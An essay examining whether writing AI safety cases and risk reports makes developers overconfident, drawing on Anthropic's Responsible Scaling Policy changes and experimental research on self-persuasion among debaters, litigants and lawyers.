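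The report still had an effect after it was finished. Anthropic uses automated filters to block dangerous requests, and its staff sometimes consider changing the filters or exempting a customer from them. Karnofsky says people have often pointed out in these discussions that the company would have to explain the change in its next update to the report. He likes this pressure because it discourages changes that increase risk but doesn't forbid them. Reluctance to explain a change might also make it harder to admit that the first version was wrong.

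Karnofsky's account deserves some weight because he was there, but it is one person's recollection of a project he helped run. He also doesn't say that anyone involved became less confident that the safeguards were good enough. He believes the consequences attached to a finding can distort a company's judgement, so he is not defending everything about these documents.

### Finding a weakness without losing confidence

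An author who finds a weak point may fix it, and fixing it can leave her more overconfident than before. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a serious incident at 8%, but the evidence warrants 12% because the safeguards have a gap she hasn't noticed. She finds and closes the gap while writing the safety case, which lowers the warranted figure to 8%. Pleased with her work, she lowers her own estimate to 3%. Writing the safety case has cut the warranted risk by a third, but she now underestimates it by five percentage points instead of four.

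The repairs on North Sea platforms therefore don't tell us much about overconfidence, even if safety cases caused all of them. A company could reasonably decide that a safer model is worth the extra overconfidence, as long as nobody uses the 3% to justify dropping a safeguard or releasing the next model sooner.

Authors' reports that writing the document helped them are also weak evidence. They can describe the weaknesses they found but not the ones they missed, and people who have spent months on a document have reason to think well of it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) point out in *Safety Cases* that even in the worst case, producing a safety case gives engineers the impression that it is valuable, so we would expect them to approve of safety cases whether or not they work.

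All three are at York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, so this criticism comes from inside the field. They reject some objections to safety cases, such as the claim that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible worry. They also think the evidence that safety cases work is poor. The main study, which Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill wrote for NASA, relies on existing literature and interviews with practitioners. Reports from large projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes".

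Habli and colleagues think researchers should ask whether safety cases do more good than the alternatives. They don't think it would help to test whether safety cases have any effect at all, because they almost certainly do, if only by taking money from other safety work. They recommend setting out rival step-by-step accounts of how a safety case changes what engineers do, including some unflattering ones, and then looking for observations that fit one account better than another.

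Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case with a detailed table of hazards and with the paperwork required by an existing software standard. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well the engineers understood the software's potential to contribute to an accident, and would count software-related safety incidents over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might matter little for ordinary wheel brakes but reduce incidents for an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along the taxiway. If so, safety cases might be most useful for unfamiliar technology such as AI.

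They concede that few managers would pay to do the same safety work several times, so they expect detailed case studies of real projects to be more practical. They imagine that such research might find, for example, that design engineers change their minds about how safe a system is when the people writing its safety case come across contradictions, but that this depends heavily on how competent and important the engineers think those writers are. If so, a safety team at an AI company could find a serious weakness and become less confident, while the people who decide on the release remain as sure as before.

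The proposed study would measure understanding and incidents, but not confidence. An AI company could add that fairly easily by privately asking the writers, the decision-makers and a comparison group, before and after drafting, to estimate the probability of a serious incident.

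## The case that the stakes, not the writing, distort the judgement

Holden Karnofsky found Anthropic's ASL-3 report very useful to write, but he thinks the danger to honest risk assessment is what happens to the company if the verdict is bad. Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky led the work on that version, and his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) explains why he had spent about a year pushing to replace the old one.

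### A verdict the company could not afford

Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, the company had to have matching safeguards in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable. An escape clause let the company lower its requirements if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, but many people, including some employees, took the policy as a promise to pause.

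Anthropic could manage the first big step, and switched on the ASL-3 safeguards without having shown that the risk was high. The next steps were much harder, because people at the company generally understood them to require protecting its models from theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that within two years, and Anthropic's leaders thought a model might well cross the relevant thresholds by then. The company would then have had to pause development, possibly for years, or slow down so much that the effect was similar.

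Staff therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could do the company enormous damage. Karnofsky also thought that a pause would do the public little good, because competitors would carry on. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

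The consequences of a verdict can change what a company reports even if nobody's beliefs change. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and failing to declare a real crossing would do nine units of harm. If a declaration only means switching on extra filters, and a false alarm does one unit of harm, she should declare a crossing whenever she thinks it more than 10% likely (1 ÷ (1 + 9)). If a declaration means a long pause, and a false alarm does 81 units of harm, she should declare one only above 90% (81 ÷ (81 + 9)). At 30%, she would declare a crossing if the result were extra filters but deny one if the result were a long pause.

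She may be right not to stop the company over a 30% chance. But under the severe rule, she has to announce the decision to carry on by writing "The model has not crossed the threshold", which readers take as a statement about the model and assume she is fairly sure of. Her published confidence is then too high, though her private confidence is fine. If she later comes to believe the sentence because so much depends on it, her private confidence is too high as well.

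This pressure can affect judgement most when the evidence is unclear, as it often was. In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" about biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

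Automated AI research raised a similar problem. Two weeks before it changed the policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the lower of two thresholds, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a judgement is this subjective, a company could easily lean, without noticing, towards the answer that brings fewer obligations. There is no sign that Anthropic did so here, and its answer spared it little work. If it had judged that the model crossed the threshold, it would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risks from a misaligned model, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

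Karnofsky thinks some pressure is useful. He credits the ASL-3 requirements with making Anthropic's filters much harder to get around than they would otherwise have been, because the goal was ambitious but achievable. He objects to goals that a company cannot reach, since its staff can then avoid disaster for the company only by finding that the goal doesn't apply yet. He proposes risk reports that describe the level of risk, whatever it is, and trigger no automatic penalty.

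Anthropic gives a different reason in the introduction to the new policy. It argues that if one company stops development alone, less careful competitors will set the pace, so it can no longer promise to meet the strictest standards regardless of what others do. That argument doesn't depend on the old policy having distorted anyone's judgement.

### What the policy requires now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months. It promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, to share what it finds, and to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its own contribution look small. The duty to investigate the case for risk partly corrects the one-sided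 search that Leveson complains about, though Anthropic decides how much effort is significant.

The people who approve the company's risk report are among those with the most to lose from an alarming one. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues then look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval and decide what the report means for development and release plans. They then send the report, their decisions and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

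An alarming report still has consequences, though none is an automatic pause. Every report must say whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks and, if so, why. Anthropic has already released those models, so it has an obvious interest in answering yes. If it finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must also analyse its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public. When that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report too. These checks are sensible, but they also give the report's writers a mild reason to find that the risk is not quite "high".

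European rules attach a heavier penalty to an unfavourable verdict. A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that the EU's code of practice still makes going ahead depend on a favourable verdict, so removing the penalty from Anthropic's policy can't have removed all the pressure to reach one.

The policy still asks for arguments that a model is safe. It recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" against catastrophe once its models reach any of four thresholds: two for weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations on its own, but it expects to meet them for known kinds of weapons and for misaligned AI.

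In one situation a verdict can still force a delay. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. If the company has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It could avoid the delay by finding that the model falls just short of "highly capable", or that a competitor is closer than it looked. Karnofsky's argument implies that staff would feel pressure to reach one of these findings.

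A company can also relieve the pressure by changing the standards it has to meet. Anthropic revised its definition of the automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a model that greatly speeds up research doesn't cross the threshold if overall progress only holds steady. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, the company stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk. It published both changes with its reasons, which may well be good. But checking only how a company applies its standards would miss any distortion in the standards themselves.

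The reports have changed less than one might expect. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still presents much of its analysis of misaligned AI as numbered claims that some harm is low, unlikely or likely to be prevented, followed by a list of limitations. Anthropic no longer faces an automatic pause, but it is still arguing for reassuring conclusions.

### Honest reports that change nothing

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, agree in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed. But they expect a pause to cause much more alarm than a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and defends releasing the model anyway. The company might become more honest about its models and also release more dangerous ones.

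The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, grants that reports are more likely to be honest and complete if they cannot block anything. He complains that the new policy has no gate that a model must pass before release, and that Anthropic judges the strength of its own arguments. He thinks that if a release matters enough, a company can always produce a safety case that it finds convincing. Releases matter a great deal to Anthropic, which was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign*. Mowshowitz's objection is awkward for Karnofsky because both rely on the theory that high stakes can distort judgement. If a costly pause can do this, so can a profitable launch, and the new policy leaves that incentive in place.

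Penalties also get safety work done, and Karnofsky accepts that it is an open question whether softer goals will work as well. One encouraging sign comes from the roadmap of non-binding safety goals that Anthropic now publishes. One goal was for the company to become at least as good at finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. However, Anthropic assessed the result itself, and finishing a research project is much easier for a company than accepting a finding that stops a launch.

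A more relevant test came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its newest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted time to strengthen the model's safeguards, and that chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's steps as voluntary. A developer can evidently hold back a model without a rule that forces it to. But six weeks is much shorter than the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared, and a chief executive can decide against a delay that is voluntary.

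Chris Painter directs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and worked with Karnofsky on the original idea for such policies. According to Engadget, he told TIME that he liked the emphasis on transparent risk reports but had a different worry, a "frog-boiling" effect. Without fixed thresholds, he fears, the danger may rise slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Mowshowitz quotes more of TIME's article in an earlier post with the same title.

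Suppose every report is honest. The first puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and each later one puts it 30% higher than the one before. After ten increases, which would take between two and a half and five years, the risk is about 1.4% a year. Nobody was ever overconfident, and no report looked very different from the last. A rule requiring a pause at 0.5% would have taken effect at the seventh increase, when the honest figure was 0.63%. It would also have given whoever wrote that report a strong reason to arrive at 0.49%. Painter and Karnofsky are both right about this example, and a company that fixes either the unnoticed rise or the pressure to understate the risk will tend to make the other worse.

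Williams and Freund also object that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version, so for now it is "grading its own homework". Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change as the best of three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it believed this would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but then it would have been tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. The third option, which it chose, was to drop the promise openly.

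Another option is to keep the penalty and have someone else give the verdict. Mowshowitz relays a commenter's point that if a company doesn't trust itself to measure capabilities when a pause depends on the result, its self-government has failed. Anthropic recommends that, across the industry, third parties decide which developers' arguments are adequate, but says that no well-established organisations yet exist to review reports like its own. Even if Karnofsky is right that the stakes distort judgement, that doesn't show that lowering them is better than finding a judge with no stake in the result.

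### How far to trust the witness

Karnofsky saw the pressure firsthand, but he is an employee defending a policy he designed. Another commenter on his post complained that he stands to become extremely rich, through his wife, if Anthropic sells shares to the public. This gives him personal as well as professional reasons to welcome the end of a rule that could have halted the company. But his statement that the company's risk assessments were under this kind of pressure is rather embarrassing for Anthropic, and he could have defended the new policy with the argument about competitors alone.

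The bigger problem is that he reports pressure but no distortion. He gives no example of a changed estimate or a softened finding. If he is right that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls, then its staff withstood the pressure in the case people cite to show its harm. He could also be wrong, since people who give in to such pressure often don't notice. Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, as saying the original approach had "distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics", but Thomas gives no example either.

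The best evidence of actual overconfidence comes from a critic, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Karnofsky posted. Habryka (2026), commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the company was on track to withstand state-backed hackers. He thought this was absurd, and they told him he lacked the expertise to judge. Karnofsky now says he sees no plausible way to reach that standard in the time available without something like a pause. If Habryka remembers these conversations correctly, the employees were badly overconfident in private as well as in public.

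It is much less clear why people at Anthropic believed in the security plan. They may have believed in it because the company would have to stop if the plan failed, as Karnofsky's account would predict. They had also defended the plan to outsiders for years, and defending it could have strengthened their belief. Or Anthropic may have attracted people who already thought the plan would work.

### Telling the three views apart

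Anthropic's change of policy doesn't isolate the effect of penalties, because the company changed several things at once. It dropped the pause, stopped asking authors to show that the company had met a standard, and told them to investigate the case for risk. If its reports became less reassuring after February 2026, any of these changes could be the cause. The models also became more capable, so the reports could be less reassuring because the models are more dangerous.

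The penalty and the writing may also work together. Karnofsky says that under the old policy, risk report writers would constantly have had to argue either that models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were good enough. In that case the penalty determines which conclusion they must defend, and they may come to believe it by defending it. Removing either the penalty or the writing would then help.

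An experimenter could separate the two by giving engineers the same evidence and assigning them at random to four groups. Half would write a safety case and half would only study the evidence. Within each half, some would learn that a finding of danger will delay a launch they care about, and the rest that it will have no effect. Everyone would then give a verdict for publication and a confidential estimate. The three views predict different results:

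| | Arguing for safety breeds belief in it | Writing exposes weak points | The stakes distort judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published confidence** | Too high whenever the authors have to argue for safety | Closer to the warranted level when authors have to write out the argument | Too high when a bad verdict is costly, whether or not anyone writes a safety case |
| **Private confidence** | Writers end up surer than colleagues who only studied the evidence | Writers end up closer to the warranted level than those colleagues, and often less sure | Writers and non-writers with the same stake are equally overconfident, or both are realistic in private and overstate their confidence in public |
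| **If the penalty for a bad verdict is removed** | Little change while authors still have to argue for safety | Little change, unless authors then look less hard for weak points | Published confidence falls towards the warranted level, and so does private confidence if the stakes had raised it |

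## Whether people come to believe a side they are assigned to argue

Debating competitions already run part of the experiment that could distinguish between these views. Organisers decide at random who argues for a motion and who argues against it, so the two groups should start with the same opinions on average. If their opinions differ once they know their sides, the assignment caused the difference. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) used this random assignment to test whether people come to believe a side they did not choose.

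### Four debating competitions

Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at two in-person competitions in 2019 and two online competitions in 2020 and 2021. Most were students, and on average they had more than two years of debating experience. In each round they learned the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without research. They answered a short survey just before the debate and another just after it, an hour later.

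Debaters estimated how likely a factual claim was to be true. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, the claim was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area did their country more harm than good. If true, this would help the side proposing the motion. Debaters also estimated how likely proposing teams were to win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Because this excluded the debater's own room, a high estimate reflected confidence in the case rather than in her own skill. Finally, debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause suited one of the sides.

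Accurate answers to the first two questions raised a debater's chance of winning a cash prize. A debater who gave a claim a 70% probability had a 91% chance of the prize if the claim was true (1 − 0.3²) and a 51% chance if it was false (1 − 0.7²). Under this rule, debaters maximize their chance of the prize by reporting what they really think, so these answers are fairly good evidence of their private confidence.

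Before anyone knew the motions, the two groups gave the same answers to the factual questions. A gap opened during the 15 minutes of preparation, and an hour of hearing the other side's arguments did not close it:

| Gap between debaters for and against the motion | Just before the debate | Just after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the motion | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
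| Confidence in the case for the motion | 5.9 points (6.9 online) | 7.9 points (online only) |
| Charity money, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

None of the changes during the debate was statistically significant. The study had about a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller drop. Online debaters answered factual questions again on the second day, after at least one unrelated debate, and the gap was still 80% as large as it had been just after the original debate.

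A safety case argues only one side, so the full gap between the two groups of debaters overstates how far an AI developer's beliefs might shift. The adjudicators, who had no side to argue, gave factual estimates between those of the two groups, and Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that both sides had moved about equally far. The shift for one debater is therefore about 3.6 points, for example from 50% to 53.6%. If the odds shift by the same proportion when probabilities are small, which is only a guess, an engineer who would otherwise put the risk of a serious incident at 5% would put it at about 4.4%. That is a much smaller drop than in the invented example at the start, where writing lowered the engineer's estimate from 5% to 3%.

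The effect also persisted when the prize rose from €5 to €50. The larger prize made no visible difference to factual beliefs. The gap in confidence was smaller with the larger prize, at 5.0 points instead of 9.0, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the prize was responsible. Debaters also had little to lose. Their expected winnings were about €0.19 lower than the adjudicators' on a question with the small prize and €2 lower on one with the large prize, and the researchers paid out on only a couple of answers per person. Modest payments evidently don't eliminate the bias, but we can infer little from this about people who would lose a great deal by being wrong.

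The average effect across the three measures was about 21% as large as the average in seven earlier laboratory studies, or about 28% without the charity question. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that journals preferred striking laboratory results and that experimenters picked topics likely to produce them. The effect did vary by topic in the debates. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average, but confidence moved slightly in the opposite direction.

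An earlier version of the paper, from 2019, gave the charity result more weight. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2019) had data only from the two in-person competitions, where people arguing for a motion chose a split about 0.3 steps more favourable to its charity. They described this as moral self-persuasion. The online competitions showed no such shift before the debate, and in the combined data the shift was statistically significant only after the debate. Schwardmann and colleagues partly blame the online survey, which put this complicated question last, when debaters were short of time and supervision was looser. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the data. The evidence that advocates change their view of the facts is stronger than the evidence that they change their values.

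### Litigants and lawyers

Some of the larger laboratory effects come from bargaining experiments by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein. In Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), *Creating Convergence*, business students played the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages about the case and guessed how much a judge had awarded, and they were rewarded for getting close. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs that received no special instructions, plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than defendants'. About a third of these pairs failed to settle within half an hour, even though every five minutes of delay cost each party $5,000 in legal fees.

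Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), reviewing this work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. An experiment they ran with two colleagues in 1995 supports this. Students who learned which side they were on before reading the case were more likely to end in deadlock than those who learned it afterwards. People who write safety cases also know their side beforehand, which was one of Leveson's complaints.

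Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated that experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role first. But the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis suggested there was most likely no effect on settlement. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the effect on the bargainers' judgements was about half the original size. The direction of the bias therefore looks more certain than its size, and anyone applying the early figures to AI developers should probably discount them heavily.

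A safety engineer is more like a litigant's lawyer than a litigant, who keeps the money after winning. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 law students at two leading American universities. They worked in groups of three on an insider-trading case, with one student arguing for the government, one arguing for the accused trader and one acting as judge. Most predicted how the Supreme Court would rule within 40 minutes of learning their role. Half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with 20% of the trader's advocates and 40% of the judges.

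Just before some students answered, Spamann also reminded them that they had been advocates and told them to answer now as a "neutral, sober observer". The reminder did not measurably reduce the gap. He points out that a 30-point difference is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased, so a strongly affected minority could account for the gap. That would matter at a company where only a few people draft the safety case.

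In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) found a similar bias among 468 law students at twelve schools who were each assigned to one side of a personal-injury case. The bias was worse among students with a strong need for clear answers. This is a concern for AI risk assessment, where the evidence is often ambiguous and companies want a clear answer before launch.

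### Bias before any argument

The debaters' beliefs had shifted before they gave their speeches. *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) tested whether beliefs shift even when people prepare no arguments.

In the first of their ten experiments, participants read about Harrison, a company executive on trial for embezzlement. The researchers told them whether he was guilty, then assigned them to defend or prosecute him in a game. To defend or prosecute him, they pressed the space bar to remove the word "GUILTY" or "INNOCENT" from the screen, with a $10 bonus for each of the five best players on each side. Participants also judged whether various acts, such as carrying an old woman's groceries or stealing a bicycle, reflected Harrison's true self. Defenders said that 77% of the good acts and 33% of the bad ones did, compared with 48% and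 69% for prosecutors.

Judgements about a stranger's true self can't be checked, so they may be easier to bias than an estimate of whether a safeguard works. But Melnikoff and Strohminger found the same bias in beliefs about guilt and punishment. It appeared among practising lawyers as well as novices, and when the researchers rewarded accuracy. In one version, people imagined representing either a chemical company or the former employee it accused of stealing trade secrets. Those who correctly guessed whether he had stolen them were entered in a $200 lottery.

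Another experiment compared people who expected to play the prosecutor with people who learned the same rules but knew they would never play. Both groups had the same information, but only the first had a reason to take a side. Melnikoff and Strohminger conclude that the incentive to advocate is enough to change beliefs.

This research supports critics of safety cases less than it first appears to, because it doesn't separate the effect of arguing a side from the effect of wanting that side to win. It shows that people who have to win an argument tend to believe it, but debaters want to place well and plaintiffs want the money. An engineer who never writes a safety case but badly wants the launch to go ahead may also come to believe the system is safe, as we would expect if people's stake in the outcome causes the bias.

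### Why advocates persuade themselves

The simplest explanation is that advocates look harder for arguments on their own side and then forget that they did. Just before a debate, debaters could think of almost one more argument for their side than for the other. This imbalance statistically accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence in the case. Stark and Milyavsky recount that law students in an early version of the accident experiment also remembered more of the arguments that favoured them. The engineer who counted four passed tests and dismissed two failures made much the same mistake.

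Selective search cannot fully explain why people come to believe their assigned side. The online debaters learned from their opponents, and the average number of opposing arguments they could list rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The share of arguments favouring their own side fell from 57% to 54.5%, yet they were no less confident in their case. Melnikoff and Strohminger's participants changed their judgements with hardly anything to search. People may also weigh arguments differently once they have a side. Hippel and Hoeppner found that this self-serving weighing fully accounted for the link between knowing one's role and failing to settle.

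Another theory holds that people believe their own case because belief makes them more convincing. Someone who argues insincerely may give herself away through nervousness, so believing her case is useful even when the case is wrong. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in 2019 with 688 laboratory participants who had taken an intelligence test. Some knew that they would later have to persuade others, face to face, that they had done well. According to Schwardmann and colleagues' review of earlier studies, these participants were about six percentage points more confident in their performance than those who did not know about the task.

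The evidence is mixed on whether believing a case helps people argue it. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side scored slightly higher with the adjudicators, but the link was only marginally significant. In *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, Eigen and Listokin (2012) studied moot court competitions, which are mock appeals for law students. The students overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured their assigned side, and their legal-writing instructors judged the more overconfident ones to be worse advocates. Conviction may help a speaker more than a writer, since an audience can see when a speaker is nervous. If so, the motive to believe one's own case should be fairly weak in an engineer drafting alone and stronger when she has to present the safety case to the board.

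A third possibility is that people adjust their beliefs to fit the role they are playing. Older experiments on essay-writing and cognitive dissonance suggest that people change their opinions to match what they have said, but a role can affect people's beliefs before they have said anything. Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner asked people to sketch the pleadings in a criminal case as an intern for the prosecution or the defence. Participants remained biased toward their assigned side after they had given up the role and no longer had a reason to favour either side. Spamann thinks this fits the idea that people reinterpret the evidence until it forms a coherent story, which they then keep. If he is right, a company can't restore an author's neutrality just by asking for her honest opinion once the safety case is finished.

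### How far this carries over to AI developers

Debaters know they got their side by chance, so the assignment is no evidence of who is right. But an engineer whose manager asks her to write a safety case can reasonably infer that well-informed colleagues already think the model is safe, so some increase in her confidence would be reasonable. A study that only compared engineers' confidence before and after they were assigned a safety case would wrongly count this increase as self-persuasion.

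Eigen and Listokin assigned sides at random because practising lawyers choose their field, firm and clients, which makes it hard to tell whether advocacy changed their beliefs or attracted people who already held them. People who work at AI companies also chose their employer, and some may have trusted its approach to safety from the start. Others may have joined because they were worried about AI, so it isn't clear whether this self-selection raises or lowers their initial estimates of risk.

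Once someone has chosen a side, the job keeps reinforcing it, which should make self-persuasion last longer. The debates hint at this. Before a debate, people whose politics suited the motion gave 4.6 points more credence to facts that helped it. This gap shrank to 1.4 points afterwards, while the gap between the assigned sides largely remained. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the debate reinforced the assigned side but not the debaters' politics, since many were arguing against their own political views. At an AI company, an author's general loyalties will more often match the conclusion she is assigned.

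The effect of months of work is less clear. In one semester, Spamann's students had five days with their role instead of under an hour, and the gap between the sides was 29 points, almost the same as in the other semesters. Eigen and Listokin's students had typically spent more than 30 hours on their case, and Spamann describes their bias as similar. The bias may therefore appear quickly and then level off, although Spamann's five-day estimate has a margin of error of 26 points either way. Months of work also bring test results that can contradict the author, which a debater never gets in 15 minutes of preparation. She may explain those results away instead of changing her mind, and no experiment here lasted long enough to show which is more likely.

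Expertise should help with some questions more than others. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with above-median experience and 10 among the rest, but the more experienced debaters' confidence in their side's case was just as biased as everyone else's. An AI researcher may therefore be hard to mislead about what a test measured but still be too sure that the whole argument holds. The comparison is loose, because debaters are experts in arguing and not in the subject of the motion. Experience in a specialist field doesn't reliably help, though. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of about 2,000 civil trials in California in which lawyers and clients often turned down settlement offers better than what they got in court. Lawyers with more years of practice did no better.

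Knowing about the bias seems to offer little protection. Adjudicators, themselves experienced debaters, predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly, yet experienced debaters still showed it. Babcock and colleagues report that bargainers who had been warned about the bias expected it in their opponents but apparently thought themselves immune. AI safety researchers often talk about motivated reasoning, but that probably doesn't make them an exception.

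Hawkins's method requires people who write safety cases to list the objections to their own argument, which most debaters and litigants never have to do. In the other half of the 1997 bargaining experiment, students first listed the weaknesses in their case, and the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676. Arguing a side should therefore sway an author less if they have to look for defeaters than if they only have to persuade. But Stark and Milyavsky note that other researchers tried a similar exercise with practising lawyers on real cases and could not reproduce the benefit. Those researchers thought that lawyers with more invested in a case might resist the exercise more.

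Developers also have much more to lose from a wrong answer than debaters do, and economic theory predicts that people distort their beliefs less when errors do them more harm. But in Engel and Glöckner's experiment, even offering €100 for an accurate prediction didn't reduce the bias. A developer's incentives also conflict, because the rewards of a launch come quickly and a catastrophe may never happen.

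People who sell financial products may be a closer comparison. Schwardmann and colleagues point to research showing that financial advisers put their own savings into the underperforming funds they earn commission for selling. During the American housing boom before the 2007–8 crisis, people who worked on the sales side of the mortgage business did worse with their own property than colleagues in other roles and people outside the industry. Nobody assigned these people to their jobs at random, so optimists may have gone into sales, but risking their own money did not make them realistic.

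## Whether a position on record is harder to revise

The debaters began to believe their side before they spoke in public. A developer who has signed a safety case faces a different problem, because new evidence keeps arriving and some of it will count against the safety case. People can be reluctant to revise what they have already stated, and this commitment effect can occur even if drafting the document did not change the author's mind.

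Suppose an engineer signs a report that gives a 3% chance that a chatbot can guide a novice through the laboratory steps for a biological weapon. A month later, outside testers get a result that is four times as likely if the chatbot can do this as if it can't. Her estimate should rise to about 11% (the odds go from 3:97 to 12:97). If she finds fault with the test and treats the result as only twice as likely, she ends up at about 6%, and a company that has promised to withdraw the model above 10% would keep it on sale. A colleague who had signed nothing might have found some of the same faults, so the commitment effect is only the part of the gap between 11% and 6% that her signature caused.

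### Writing a judgement down

In an early experiment on this question, Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 students which of three lines matched a fourth (*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, 1955). The task was easy, but in most rounds the other participants seemed to agree on a wrong answer. In one version, the students sat behind partitions and saw panel lights that supposedly showed the others' answers but that the experimenters controlled.

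Students who wrote nothing down made an average of 5.92 errors by agreeing with the group. Those who wrote their own answer on an erasable pad before seeing the lights, and wiped it off after each round, averaged 3.90, even though nobody else would ever know what they had written. Students who wrote on an ordinary sheet of paper, which they didn't sign or hand in, averaged only 1.37. Those who signed the sheet and handed it in made about as many errors, 1.38.

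Deutsch and Gerard guessed that the students with unsigned sheets felt others could see what they had written. Each of these groups had only 11 to 13 people, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect of signing. But it suggests that an internal draft could commit its author to a position well before the company publishes anything.

Stubbornness made these students more accurate, because their first answer was normally right and the group was wrong. Stubbornness would do harm if an engineer's first estimate was wrong and the new information came from a good test. But it could also protect her from group pressure, since she will probably find it easier to stick to an estimate of 8% if she writes it down before she hears that everyone else on the team says 2%. Deutsch and Gerard similarly concluded that social pressure can support independent judgement as well as undermine it.

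### Writing what one doesn't believe

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance is one explanation for why people might come to believe what they have said. People feel uncomfortable when their beliefs clash with what they have done, and since they can't undo what they did, they change the belief.

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. They paid some students $1 for this and others $20. On a scale from −5 to +5, the $1 group later rated the tasks at +1.35 and the $20 group at −0.05, while students who had told no lie rated them at −0.45. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, whereas the students who got $1 had to convince themselves that they had more or less told the truth.

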